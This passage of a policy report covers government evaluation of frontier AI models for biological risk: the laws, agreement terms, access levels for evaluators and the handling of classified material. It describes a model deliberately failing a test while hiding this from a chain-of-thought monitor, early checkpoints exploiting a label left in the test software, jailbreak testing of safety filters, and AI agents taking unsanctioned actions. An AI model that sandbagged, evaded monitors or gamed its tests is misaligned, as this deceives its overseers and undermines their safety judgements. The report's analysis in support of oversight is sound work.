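Two newer California laws may help to fill that gap. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered firms from selling the audits it covers. LaCasse notes that neither law requires developers to build in a "kill switch", as a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have done. How well biological risks are assessed will depend largely on which organisations the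 agency designates, because one without biologists could do little more than read the developer's own report.

OpenAI would prefer the states not to do this kind of work. Lehane thinks they should not manage significant national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts with access to classified systems can do better. This fairly describes who has the expertise on biological weapons, but it also suits a company that would rather deal with one regulator than with fifty. The federal experts also have no legal duty to do the reviews.

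### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, although members had proposed quite a few. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an early one in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory Energy Department testing programme for any developer whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power. That would have put testing in the same department as the national laboratories, which would have suited biological evaluations.

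The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from 2026, was milder. It included a voluntary federal testing programme and would have stopped states for three years from regulating AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

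In September, senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and, again, override state laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

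*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three more serious proposals on 4 December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.
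- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act would probably help biological evaluation the most, because government evaluators could use classified knowledge. The other two bills would need some way to give independent testers access to that knowledge. All three will probably have to be reintroduced, since bills that have not passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

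Mandatory testing can also do little to constrain developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block the release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The requirement would therefore bind companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to complete evaluations on time. The framework also leaves "severe risk" undefined, which matters for biology because the term could cover only pandemics or also include toxins and attacks on livestock.

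### Is voluntary testing too weak, or already compulsory?

Some critics of the federal arrangements think voluntary review fails because a company can withdraw, while others think the government has already made review compulsory without admitting it.

The first concern, raised by the Congressional Research Service, is that review under the order could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the time allowed is too short. A company can also avoid scrutiny while staying in the programme. It can hand over the model a week before launch, or leave out the helpful-only version, and still tell the public that the government tested it. This criticism is right as the terms are written, since nothing in the order or in NIST's descriptions of the CAISI agreements would prevent a company from doing this.

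The argument that voluntary review amounts to licensing rests on events in June and July 2026. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a left-leaning think tank, argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatens every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the political right, reached much the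 same conclusion in June.

The administration replies that it is simply working with industry. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a White House spokeswoman calling the order a "common-sense approach" that balances innovation and security. The order expressly states that it does not create any mandatory licensing or preclearance, and it allows a 30-day review, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The law supports the administration in one respect because, as Just Security explains, a real licensing requirement would need a statute, and the courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose one without it.

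That legal protection helps only a company that is willing to refuse and then sue. OpenAI agreed to the request, so there was no order for a court to strike down, and nobody can tell what would have happened if it had refused. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has since put more pressure on frontier developers by setting a deadline of 31 December 2026 for them to hire outside safety auditors. Whether developers must comply depends on which legal power the deadline rests on.

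Developers mostly say that they want government testing, but with clearer rules. When Microsoft signed with CAISI, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that industry could not do evaluations tied to national security and public safety on its own. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* says the government has classified intelligence and expertise in defence against biological weapons that no company can replicate. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said the GPT-5.6 process should not become the long-term default. By September, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national requirements. It has a commercial interest in these, since a published standard would also apply to its competitors and make its own release dates easier to predict.

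For cyber capability, "licensing in all but name" fairly describes how the government treated the two leading companies that summer, although two cases in one month are limited evidence. The worry that developers could walk away from voluntary agreements is more serious for biology. The pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI arose from fears about hacking, and the order gives officials no biological threshold to apply. A developer could skip a biological evaluation without breaking a federal rule and perhaps without any official noticing. Someone who cares about biological risk therefore has reason to want a law, even if they think the government already has too much informal power over releases.

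### The clauses an agreement needs

Until such a law exists, the written agreement has to do most of the work. It should cover at least eight matters.

1. Scope: The agreement should name biology, state the threat models, and list which versions of the model the evaluators will test. It should also say when an update is large enough to need a new evaluation. Without this, a developer can satisfy a promise of "national security testing" with cyber tests alone.

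2. Timing: The parties need a start date, an end date and a rule for what happens when time runs out. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that the GPT-5.6 episode left all of this undefined, and proposes a maximum period after which the developer may release the model. That is reasonable if the clock starts only when the evaluators have everything the developer promised them. If an evaluation is unfinished at the deadline, the developer should have to say so publicly. Thirty days is enough for computer tests but not for a laboratory study like the eight-week trial in Cambridge, so the agreement should let longer studies continue after release.

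3. Access: The developer should commit to a stated access level, including whether evaluators will get a helpful-only version. "Appropriate access" leaves the decision to whoever is under most pressure on the day.

4. Confidentiality: The order's list is a useful start, since it covers cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The agreement should also name every agency and office that may see the results. A developer that works with Britain as well should ask whether its American terms allow it to share the same model with UK AISI. Conner counts sharing with foreign governments among the unanswered questions about the federal framework.

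5. Ownership of results: The evaluator normally needs to keep its test questions, and the developer needs enough detail to fix what went wrong. The agreement should say who holds the model's answers, some of which may be hazardous, and should forbid the developer to train on the questions, which would spoil the test for later models.

6. Right to publish: Each side should be free to publish a summary after giving the other a fixed period to object. The only valid objections should be that the text would reveal hazardous, classified or commercially secret information. Embarrassment should not count. The agreement should also stop a developer from announcing that a government tested its model while keeping an unfavourable result quiet.

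7. Duty to respond: The 2024 memoranda, as NIST described them, had the institute offering feedback, with no mention of what the companies had to do with it. A better clause would require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing before release, saying what it has changed or why it has changed nothing. The evaluator needs a deadline too, because findings that arrive after launch are much harder to act on.

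8. Exit: Either side may want to leave, and a change of government can rewrite an agreement without either wanting to, as CAISI's renegotiation showed. The clause should set a notice period, require both sides to return or destroy sensitive material, and keep the confidentiality rules in force afterwards. If a developer leaves while an evaluation is under way, the agency should be free to announce that it left.

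## Giving government evaluators access to a model

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model but gives little detail on what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define the term more precisely. They propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, based on how much of the model an evaluator can access, how much the company discloses about it, and how long the evaluator has. The levels cover dangerous capabilities in general, and the last two columns of this table apply them to biology.

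| Level | What the evaluator gets | Biological questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box access, minimal information | Prompts and answers; a helpful-only version; filters that can be switched off; a list of safeguards and of sensitive topics in the training data | Does the model match experts at solving laboratory problems? Does the release version refuse dangerous requests? | Whether better methods would draw out more ability |
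| AL2: grey-box access, substantial information | Also further training of the model, the probabilities behind its answers, filter responses, and the company's test methods | How much better at biology does the model get with further training? How did the filters respond to a dangerous request? | Whether the model is hiding an ability; how much biology it learned from |
| AL3: white-box access, comprehensive information | Also the model's internal calculations, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Is a low score genuine? Which training material might explain a worrying skill? | Whether a person could do the work in a laboratory, and whether anyone would try |

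"Black-box" means that evaluators can question the model but cannot look inside it. AL1 also gives them the helpful-only version and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is enough to run most of the question sets and computer tasks now used in biology evaluations. A low score is hard to interpret, however, because the evaluator can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or whether better prompts would have drawn it out.

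AL2 lets evaluators fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose, and so better estimate the most it could do. This matters especially if customers will be able to fine-tune the product themselves. Evaluators can also see the probability the model gave to each possible answer. If it gave the right answer 45% and a wrong one 50%, an evaluator who saw only the chosen answer might record a plain failure and miss how close the model was to answering correctly. Seeing the probabilities also reduces the number of repeat runs needed for a reliable score. But AL2 adds nothing to AL1 on training data, because Charnock and colleagues could find no company that had disclosed more.

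At AL3, evaluators can examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally, for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. The evidence that this works comes from models anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has tried it on a closed model.

The case for trying it has become stronger. In an experiment described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI told Astra to fail a test of dangerous knowledge deliberately and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate failures, compared with nearly 100% of those by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, and it did not conceal its reasoning when OpenAI merely mentioned the monitor. Still, reading the chain of thought was one of the better ways for an AL1 evaluator to recognise a faked low score,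 and evaluators can now rely on it less.

Deeper access carries greater security risks. With AL1, the main danger is misuse or theft of the helpful-only version. AL2 includes probabilities, which a skilled person can use to work out details of the model's design. A leaked record of how evaluators got past the filters would also help an attacker. AL3 could in extreme cases let someone reconstruct part of the model. Charnock and colleagues think existing technical and legal protections can handle the risks of AL2, and they consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for big jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result.

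A company can combine items from different levels, so an agreement should list the promised items as well as name a level. For a biological evaluation of a major new model, AL2 is a reasonable request, with one or two items from AL3 if the evaluators suspect that a low score is not genuine.

### Which version of the model to test

One of OpenAI's tests of Astra shows how much refusals can distort a capability score when evaluators lack a helpful-only version of the model. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work. Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert mark of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90.00%. The model's real ability lies between the two scores, and testing a helpful-only version would have removed most of the uncertainty.

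A helpful-only version can also differ from the release version in ability. On a test of predicting how small changes affect a human protein, the release version of Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, where 1 would be perfect. On another biology test, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the release version 0.42. Evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do should therefore run both and keep the higher score.

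Anyone who steals a helpful-only version gets a capable model that seldom refuses. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI supports its case that its biological safeguards are adequate with three claims, one of which is that it has extra security against such theft. A version with fewer refusals removed would reduce the danger. For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio a version called "bio-railfree", which suggests that the company had removed only the refusals about biology. Requesting such a version is sensible when the model is also dangerous at hacking, as Astra is.

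The other choice is whether to give evaluators an early or a final checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at some point in its training. Early access leaves time to act on what they find. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR, a non-profit that evaluated the model for risks from autonomous AI, observed that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to deal with it would already have passed. Testing early checkpoints also exposes faults in the tests. On one biology test, some early versions of Astra used a label left in the test software to work out how many correct answers to look for, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire the test.

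A result from an early checkpoint, however, may not hold for the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every finding should state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. For a biological evaluation, those conditions would include the exact checkpoint and the safeguards around it. Each extra checkpoint outside the company is also another unreleased model to protect, and OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints. Evaluators can use early checkpoints to prepare their tests and give early warnings, but they should base their conclusions on the final one.

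### Tools, computing power and documents

A model that can search the web and run software may do far better at biology than the same model answering from memory, so evaluators should have at least the tools that customers will get. But a model with web search may find the test answers online, so it is worth running the tests both with and without search.

Giving a model tools creates a security risk, since a model connected to the internet can affect systems outside the test. In August 2026, after an incident in which AI exploited systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced isolated testing environments and restricted network and tool access for its more capable models. Such limits make testing safer but make the test setup less like the product. A government team working under these limits should record which tools were missing, because their absence could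 explain a low score.

Evaluators also need computing power, and the developer usually controls how much they can use the model. One measured part of OpenAI's automated search for ways past Astra's cyber and biological safeguards took about 200,000 GPU-hours. An agency with an ordinary customer's usage limits could not come close to that, and might not even get enough answers for a statistically sound result. The developer should raise the limits and pay for the computing. Higher limits would also let someone who steals an evaluator's account do more with it, so these accounts should belong to named people and expire automatically.

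Documents help evaluators decide where to look. The most useful ones for biology describe which biological topics the developer removed from the training data, how the filters work, and what the developer's own tests found. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with national institutes.

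Companies sometimes give assurances in place of documents. For the GPT-5 evaluation, OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. Such statements have some value, and a company would take a risk by making a false one. But an evaluator who relies on them is trusting the company on points that could overturn the result. Brundage and colleagues think audits able to rule out serious deception by a company are not yet feasible.

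Documents about safeguards would greatly help an attacker, and details of training data could help a competitor. The company can keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on its premises, where a few members of the evaluation team read them under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This takes staff time, but a leak would be much more damaging.

### Where the testing takes place

Most outside evaluators use a model over the internet, through an interface (API) to the developer's own computers. This is the safest arrangement for the developer, because the weights, the numbers that make up the model, never leave the company. It is less safe for the government, because the developer can read every question unless it switches off its logs, and a question based on intelligence about a real weapons programme might reveal that intelligence.

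If the model runs on government computers, evaluators can keep their questions private, but someone could steal the weights from there as well as from the developer. The agency also needs powerful hardware and engineers who can make an unfamiliar model run properly. The developer's filters and account monitoring may not come with the model, so this arrangement suits capability tests better than safeguard tests.

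Testing in a classified environment adds protection for what the government knows. NIST says that CAISI's agreements "support testing in classified environments", but doesn't say whether the weights are moved there. Without internet access, the model couldn't search the web. A developer's engineer without a clearance might not be allowed to see the error that needs fixing. Both sides also take a risk, because the government has to let a company's software into a protected facility and the company has to trust security that it probably can't inspect. The rules on classified material, covered in the next section, determine who may read the results.

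In principle, a government could run its questions on a company's model inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, without either side seeing what the other had put in. Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools probably need to become more efficient and easier to use before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

For now, it makes sense to split the testing between two environments. Safeguard tests and ordinary capability tests can run on the developer's systems, where the real filters are. A small set of questions that draw on secret knowledge can go to a helpful-only version of the model in a protected government environment. The agency should also run a few harmless questions in both places to check that the model performs equally well.

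### The 2025 collaborations

The most detailed public accounts of government access are about safeguards. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with CAISI and UK AISI.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that UK AISI began testing the company's biological safeguards in May 2025. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer, in July and of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute:

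- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal policy on what counts as biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the AI monitors that check conversations for dangerous content
- the option of having particular protections switched off, including the system that bans suspicious accounts

The institute's team combined biosecurity specialists with people skilled at attacking AI systems. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get past the safeguards on many different forbidden requests. When the team found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard and the institute tested it again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations so that the testers could follow up on their findings.

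UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining the filters. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before succeeding.

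OpenAI does not say how long the biological repairs took. Its account gives a repair time only for a separate project, in which CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. CAISI found two faults that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day. This does not show how quickly biological safeguards can be repaired, because correcting a software fault can be much simpler than retraining a filter to separate dangerous biology from legitimate research.

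There is a little more evidence from private testers. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, 16 people with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions about its biological safeguards, and 16 of the submissions exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI says that, before release, it either made a change in response to each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

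Anthropic worked with both institutes on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get dangerous help from its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the testers examined several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic supplied models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They also received descriptions of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, detailed content rules and direct access to the filters' scores. The scores showed testers whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to success, whereas an ordinary user would learn only that the filter had blocked the request.

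Anthropic was in daily contact with the government teams during critical phases. It patched some of the weaknesses they found. After one attack, it redesigned the structure of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using another successful attack to improve the filters. Anthropic did not report how long any of the repairs took.

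The government bodies confirm the main points. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that both companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards. NIST says CAISI's work with UK AISI led to concrete security improvements at both companies. Neither body published its own list of findings, so outsiders can't check how many weaknesses remained or how serious they were.

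By the standards of Charnock and colleagues, the institutes' access to safeguards reached AL2 in important respects. Neither company mentions letting the institutes fine-tune a model or see its answer probabilities, which would have mattered more for capability tests. The unusual access also makes the results harder to interpret because, as OpenAI points out, some of the failures UK AISI found would have been much harder to find without inside information. The best procedure is to search with privileged access, so that the developer learns what to repair, and then repeat any successful attack from an ordinary account with every protection switched on. The repeat test gives a better indication of the danger to the public.

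### How much time evaluators need

These collaborations lasted for months, but access to a new model can be very short. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI had less than a week in 2025 to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and the researchers found no company that had given outside evaluators more than that. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on existing tests and can find only the more obvious problems. FAR.AI, a private group, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing ChatGPT Agent and found three weaknesses, each of which let testers bypass some but not all of the biological safeguards.

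Giving evaluators more time also burdens the developer, which has to supervise outsiders and protect an unreleased model for longer, and may have to delay the launch. Deeper access can partly make up for a shorter evaluation. For example, evaluators who can see answer probabilities need fewer repeat runs. Extra documents help less, because evaluators in a hurry have no time to read them.

The illustrative schedule below covers 30 calendar days (20 to 22 business days), the most that the president's executive order provides for. In the first case, the evaluators have the final model and its safeguards from the start. In the second, they work on an earlier checkpoint until the final model arrives on day 20.

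| Stage | Final model on day 1 | Final model on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Days 1–3 | Day 20 |
| Capability tests | Days 4–12 | Days 21–24 |
| Safeguard tests | Days 13–20 | Days 25–28 |
| Discussion with the developer | Days 21–23 | Days 29–30 |
| Repair and retest | Days 24–30 | No time left |

During set-up, the evaluators open their accounts, confirm which version they have, and ask it some harmless questions to check that it performs as the developer expects. They spend the next nine days testing the helpful-only version on question sets and longer computer tasks. Biologists read the answers that a machine can't grade reliably. The safeguard team then attacks the release version. The evaluators should report any serious finding to the developer the same day. The three days of discussion give both sides time to agree on what each result means. In the last week the developer has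 perhaps three days for repairs, and the evaluators have four to repeat the successful attacks, try variations on them, and check that the repaired filters still let ordinary biologists work.

If the final model arrives on day 20, only 11 days remain. Set-up takes one day, since the accounts and tests already exist. The capability team has four days instead of nine, which is enough to rerun the automated tests but probably not for biologists to read many long answers. The safeguard team can repeat the attacks that worked on the earlier checkpoint. If those attacks fail, new ones might still work, and the team has four days to invent them. The largest loss is the final week. Without it, the developer may still repair what the evaluators find, but nobody outside the company will have checked the repair before launch.

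The first 19 days of testing still have some value. The evaluators can run the same sample of tests on both versions, and if the scores are close, the earlier capability results probably still apply. If the final model does clearly better at biology, or has different safeguards, the earlier results are mainly useful for comparison. If the agreement counts the 30 days only from when the evaluators have everything the developer promised, testing would end on day 49 instead of day 30, or a few days earlier because the set-up is already done. Otherwise "30 days of government testing" would be misleading, since the government had the final model for only 11 days.

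## Handling hazardous, classified and commercial information

Once testing starts, the evaluators hold three kinds of material that they cannot share freely. Some of the model's answers could help someone cause harm, some of the questions may come from intelligence, and the company's documents explain how its model and filters work. Each kind needs separate handling because a different person decides who may read it, and permission from one of them does not replace permission from the others.

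### Three reasons for secrecy

| | Biological information hazard | State secret | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for secrecy | It could help someone cause harm | Disclosure would damage national security | Competitors would gain from it |
| Example | A model's correct answer to a dangerous question | The intelligence behind a test question | How a developer trains its filters |
| Who decides | Usually whoever holds it: a developer, an evaluator, a journal | An official with the power to classify | The company |
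| Who may see it | People who need it for their work | People with a clearance and a need to know | People the company allows, usually under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Penalty for a leak | Often none, unless the leak also breaks a contract or another law | Prosecution | A lawsuit, or prosecution for a US federal employee |

Biological information hazards have the weakest legal protection. The US Atomic Energy Act, on its usual reading, makes the design of a nuclear weapon secret from the moment anyone works it out, but no equivalent law covers biology. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, lets American officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. The government therefore normally cannot classify an alarmingly good answer that a model gives in a developer's own test, though it probably can if CAISI gets the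 same answer using questions drawn from intelligence.

Protecting a model's hazardous answers depends mostly on contracts and good judgement. The contract should say where the evaluators store the answers, who may copy them and when to delete them. Only the biologists who grade the answers need to read them. An engineer needs to know which question crashed the software, and a manager needs the score. American agencies have a further reason to hold as few of these answers as possible, because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified material and trade secrets but has no general exemption for hazardous biological information.

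The 2009 order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. A publication clause that rules out embarrassment as a reason to object to publication places the same limit on companies and evaluators, who might otherwise label a bad result an "information hazard" or "commercially confidential".

When material is secret for two reasons, a reader has to qualify under both sets of rules, and lifting one restriction leaves the other in place. For example, an account of how testers got past a company's biology filter is both a trade secret and a hazard. Even if the company gives up its commercial claim, the evaluators should still refuse to publish the method. Similarly, an agency may declassify an old weapons-programme report whose technical passages are still dangerous. Each document should carry a separate label for each reason, naming the person who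 can lift that restriction, so that someone who wants to release the document a year later knows whom to ask.

Information is most awkward to handle when it is classified and concerns a company's own product. A government team might use classified questions to find a weakness in a model, but be unable to share the finding because nobody at the company is allowed to read it.

### When a company cannot learn why the government is worried

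Government evaluators may learn how a company's filters work, how capable its model is at biology without safeguards and what the company's own tests found, but they may be able to tell the company very little in return. Under the president's order on frontier models, the NSA's director decides when to share the government's classified assessments with developers, as Senator Ted Budd's office noted in its June letter. Those assessments are about cyberattacks, so what a developer learns about a biological finding depends on its agreement with CAISI and on the officials involved.

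If officials tell a developer that its model is too helpful on a broad topic but cannot say which part worries them, the developer can block the whole topic, which shuts out vaccine researchers, or guess at a narrower repair and risk missing the danger. The developer also cannot correct the officials if they are wrong. For instance, they may not know that the model gives a different answer half the time. But governments sometimes have good reason to stay silent, because the question alone could reveal what an intelligence service knows and put its source at risk.

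The most direct remedy is for the company to employ people with security clearances. In the United States, an employee normally needs a government sponsor, and the company needs its own clearance, which involves checks on foreign ownership. This can take many months, so a developer that waits for a worrying result before applying has started too late. A cleared employee still can't share classified reasons with colleagues who lack clearances, and so may have to ask an engineer for a change without explaining it. The company should therefore seek clearances for someone who understands the filters and someone who can delay a release, rather than only for its lobbyists.

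Another remedy is to write a summary at a lower classification. Intelligence agencies call a passage written for wider release a "tearline", because readers could tear it off the page and pass it on. It keeps the conclusion and leaves out the source. A developer cannot act on a statement as vague as "We have concerns about biology", so a useful tearline would state which behaviour to change, how serious the problem is, how confident the agency is, and when it needs a reply.

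If the evaluators run the test in a classified environment, somebody has to review the results before release, and that may take longer than the developer has before launch. The agency can save time by deciding in advance which results can be released, such as the total score and a list of broad topics. It could also write a substitute test, with harmless questions that require the same skill. If several models get similar scores on both tests, a developer can use the substitute to check its fixes to the model without seeing the original questions. Writing the substitute takes biologists extra time, and it stops being useful if a later model does well on one test and badly on the other.

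### Foreign staff and allied institutes

The United States normally gives clearances only to its own citizens. It can grant limited access to foreigners with rare skills, but not at the highest level. AI companies recruit all over the world, so the best person to repair a filter may well be ineligible. A British employee of Google DeepMind, a CAISI partner with headquarters in London, might have a British clearance but could read a classified American document only if the United States had marked it as releasable to Britain. Even close allies cannot read a document marked NOFORN, meaning "not releasable to foreign nationals".

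When UK AISI works with CAISI, the agency that produced classified information usually keeps control of it, so the British institute could not pass a classified American finding to a third country without asking. Sharing trade secrets requires separate permission from the developer. An organiser can easily get one of these permissions and forget the other.

For a joint evaluation, the simplest solution is to build the shared part entirely from unclassified questions. Each country can then run its classified questions separately and tell the other whether the results changed its overall judgement. The countries share less detail this way, and neither can check the other's classified work. But waiting for two governments to clear every question could easily use up the whole testing period.

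### What developers tell one another and governments

A technique that gets past one company's biology filter may work on another's. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and worrying capabilities. They can describe how an attack works without passing on the dangerous answers it produced. The arrangement left out xAI and the Chinese developers, and a government does not automatically learn what the companies tell each other. Because the companies compete, they may also be slow to admit a weakness just before a launch.

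Developers also learn things from real users that no test can show them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its case studies concern biology. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards in response.

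*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the five cases involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. In one case, a user asked for help with a grant application for such research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Anthropic's systems blocked the request, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

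Anthropic's conclusion was more careful than the headlines, which made this sound like a series of foiled attacks. It could not tell whether the research was legitimate, since work that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. It chose caution because missing a real case could do so much harm. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation", quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" are connected with significant research of this kind and routinely get around its access controls, not as evidence that Claude had made a biological attack imminent.

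That conclusion should affect which threat models evaluators choose. Many uplift studies recruit beginners, but several of the users in these cases seem to have been scientists whose requests looked like ordinary research. A safeguard test made up of crude requests for weapons would not cover requests like theirs. Evaluators could base more realistic tests on these cases, replacing the real details with harmless ones.

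The cases also show why companies and governments need to share information with each other. The company can see the conversation, but a government may know that the institute named in a grant application works for a foreign army. Anthropic thinks protecting this kind of content will require information about accounts and institutions to check that users are legitimate, along with some retention of user data. A company could check users much better with government help, but keeping more data reduces the privacy of ordinary biologists.

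Developers mostly decide for themselves what to pass on about attempted misuse. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". State incident laws probably don't help much. California's mainly covers harm that has already happened, theft of a model and loss of control, and a blocked grant application doesn't fall under any of these. An agreement with a government institute should therefore specify which kinds of attempted misuse the developer will report, to whom and how quickly, and what the government will tell the developer in return.

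The published cases do not show how common such attempts are, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, and says they are not typical misuse. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Ortutay notes, so it had a commercial reason to look vigilant. Even so, the report gives outsiders rare evidence of what people actually try to do with a frontier model in biology.

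### What governments publish

UK AISI at first shared its results mainly within government and with the companies concerned. When it published findings on five models in May 2024, it identified the models only by colours. It has since become much more open. Its publications now include an evaluation of a named Chinese model and a report on an incident in its own cyber testing, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Reporting its own accidents makes its findings about developers' weaknesses more credible.

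The American institute began in much the same way. In November 2024 it and its British counterpart published joint test results, including some on biology, for a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause public reports. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the instruction on 9 June, relying on unnamed sources, and the Office of Senator Budd cited the story in its letter. According to Gizmodo, the Journal named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction, and linked the decision to concern that advanced models could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

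The Associated Press story that ABC News published in November supports the Journal's account, reporting that the centre has stopped publishing its research. That is slightly too broad. On 23 July CAISI and the British institute released UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and they updated it on 12 August. On 24 November the American centre, by then renamed, asked for public comments on draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI.)

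The two documents are consistent with a pause that covers results on American frontier models but not work on Chinese models or on methods. The Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyberattacks and mostly treats the leading American models as a group. The pause was meant to be temporary, but the Associated Press found the centre still silent three months after the administration finished the framework under the June order. The instruction therefore probably still applies to the results that matter most here. People who want to know what CAISI found when it tested an American model for biological risks have to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose.

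There is a reasonable case for some restraint, because a public ranking of models by their skill at dangerous biology would show an attacker which one to use. But that is a reason to leave out details, and the government did not apply it consistently. Four days before the date by which Kimi K3 was due to be available for anyone to download, the joint assessment reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks.

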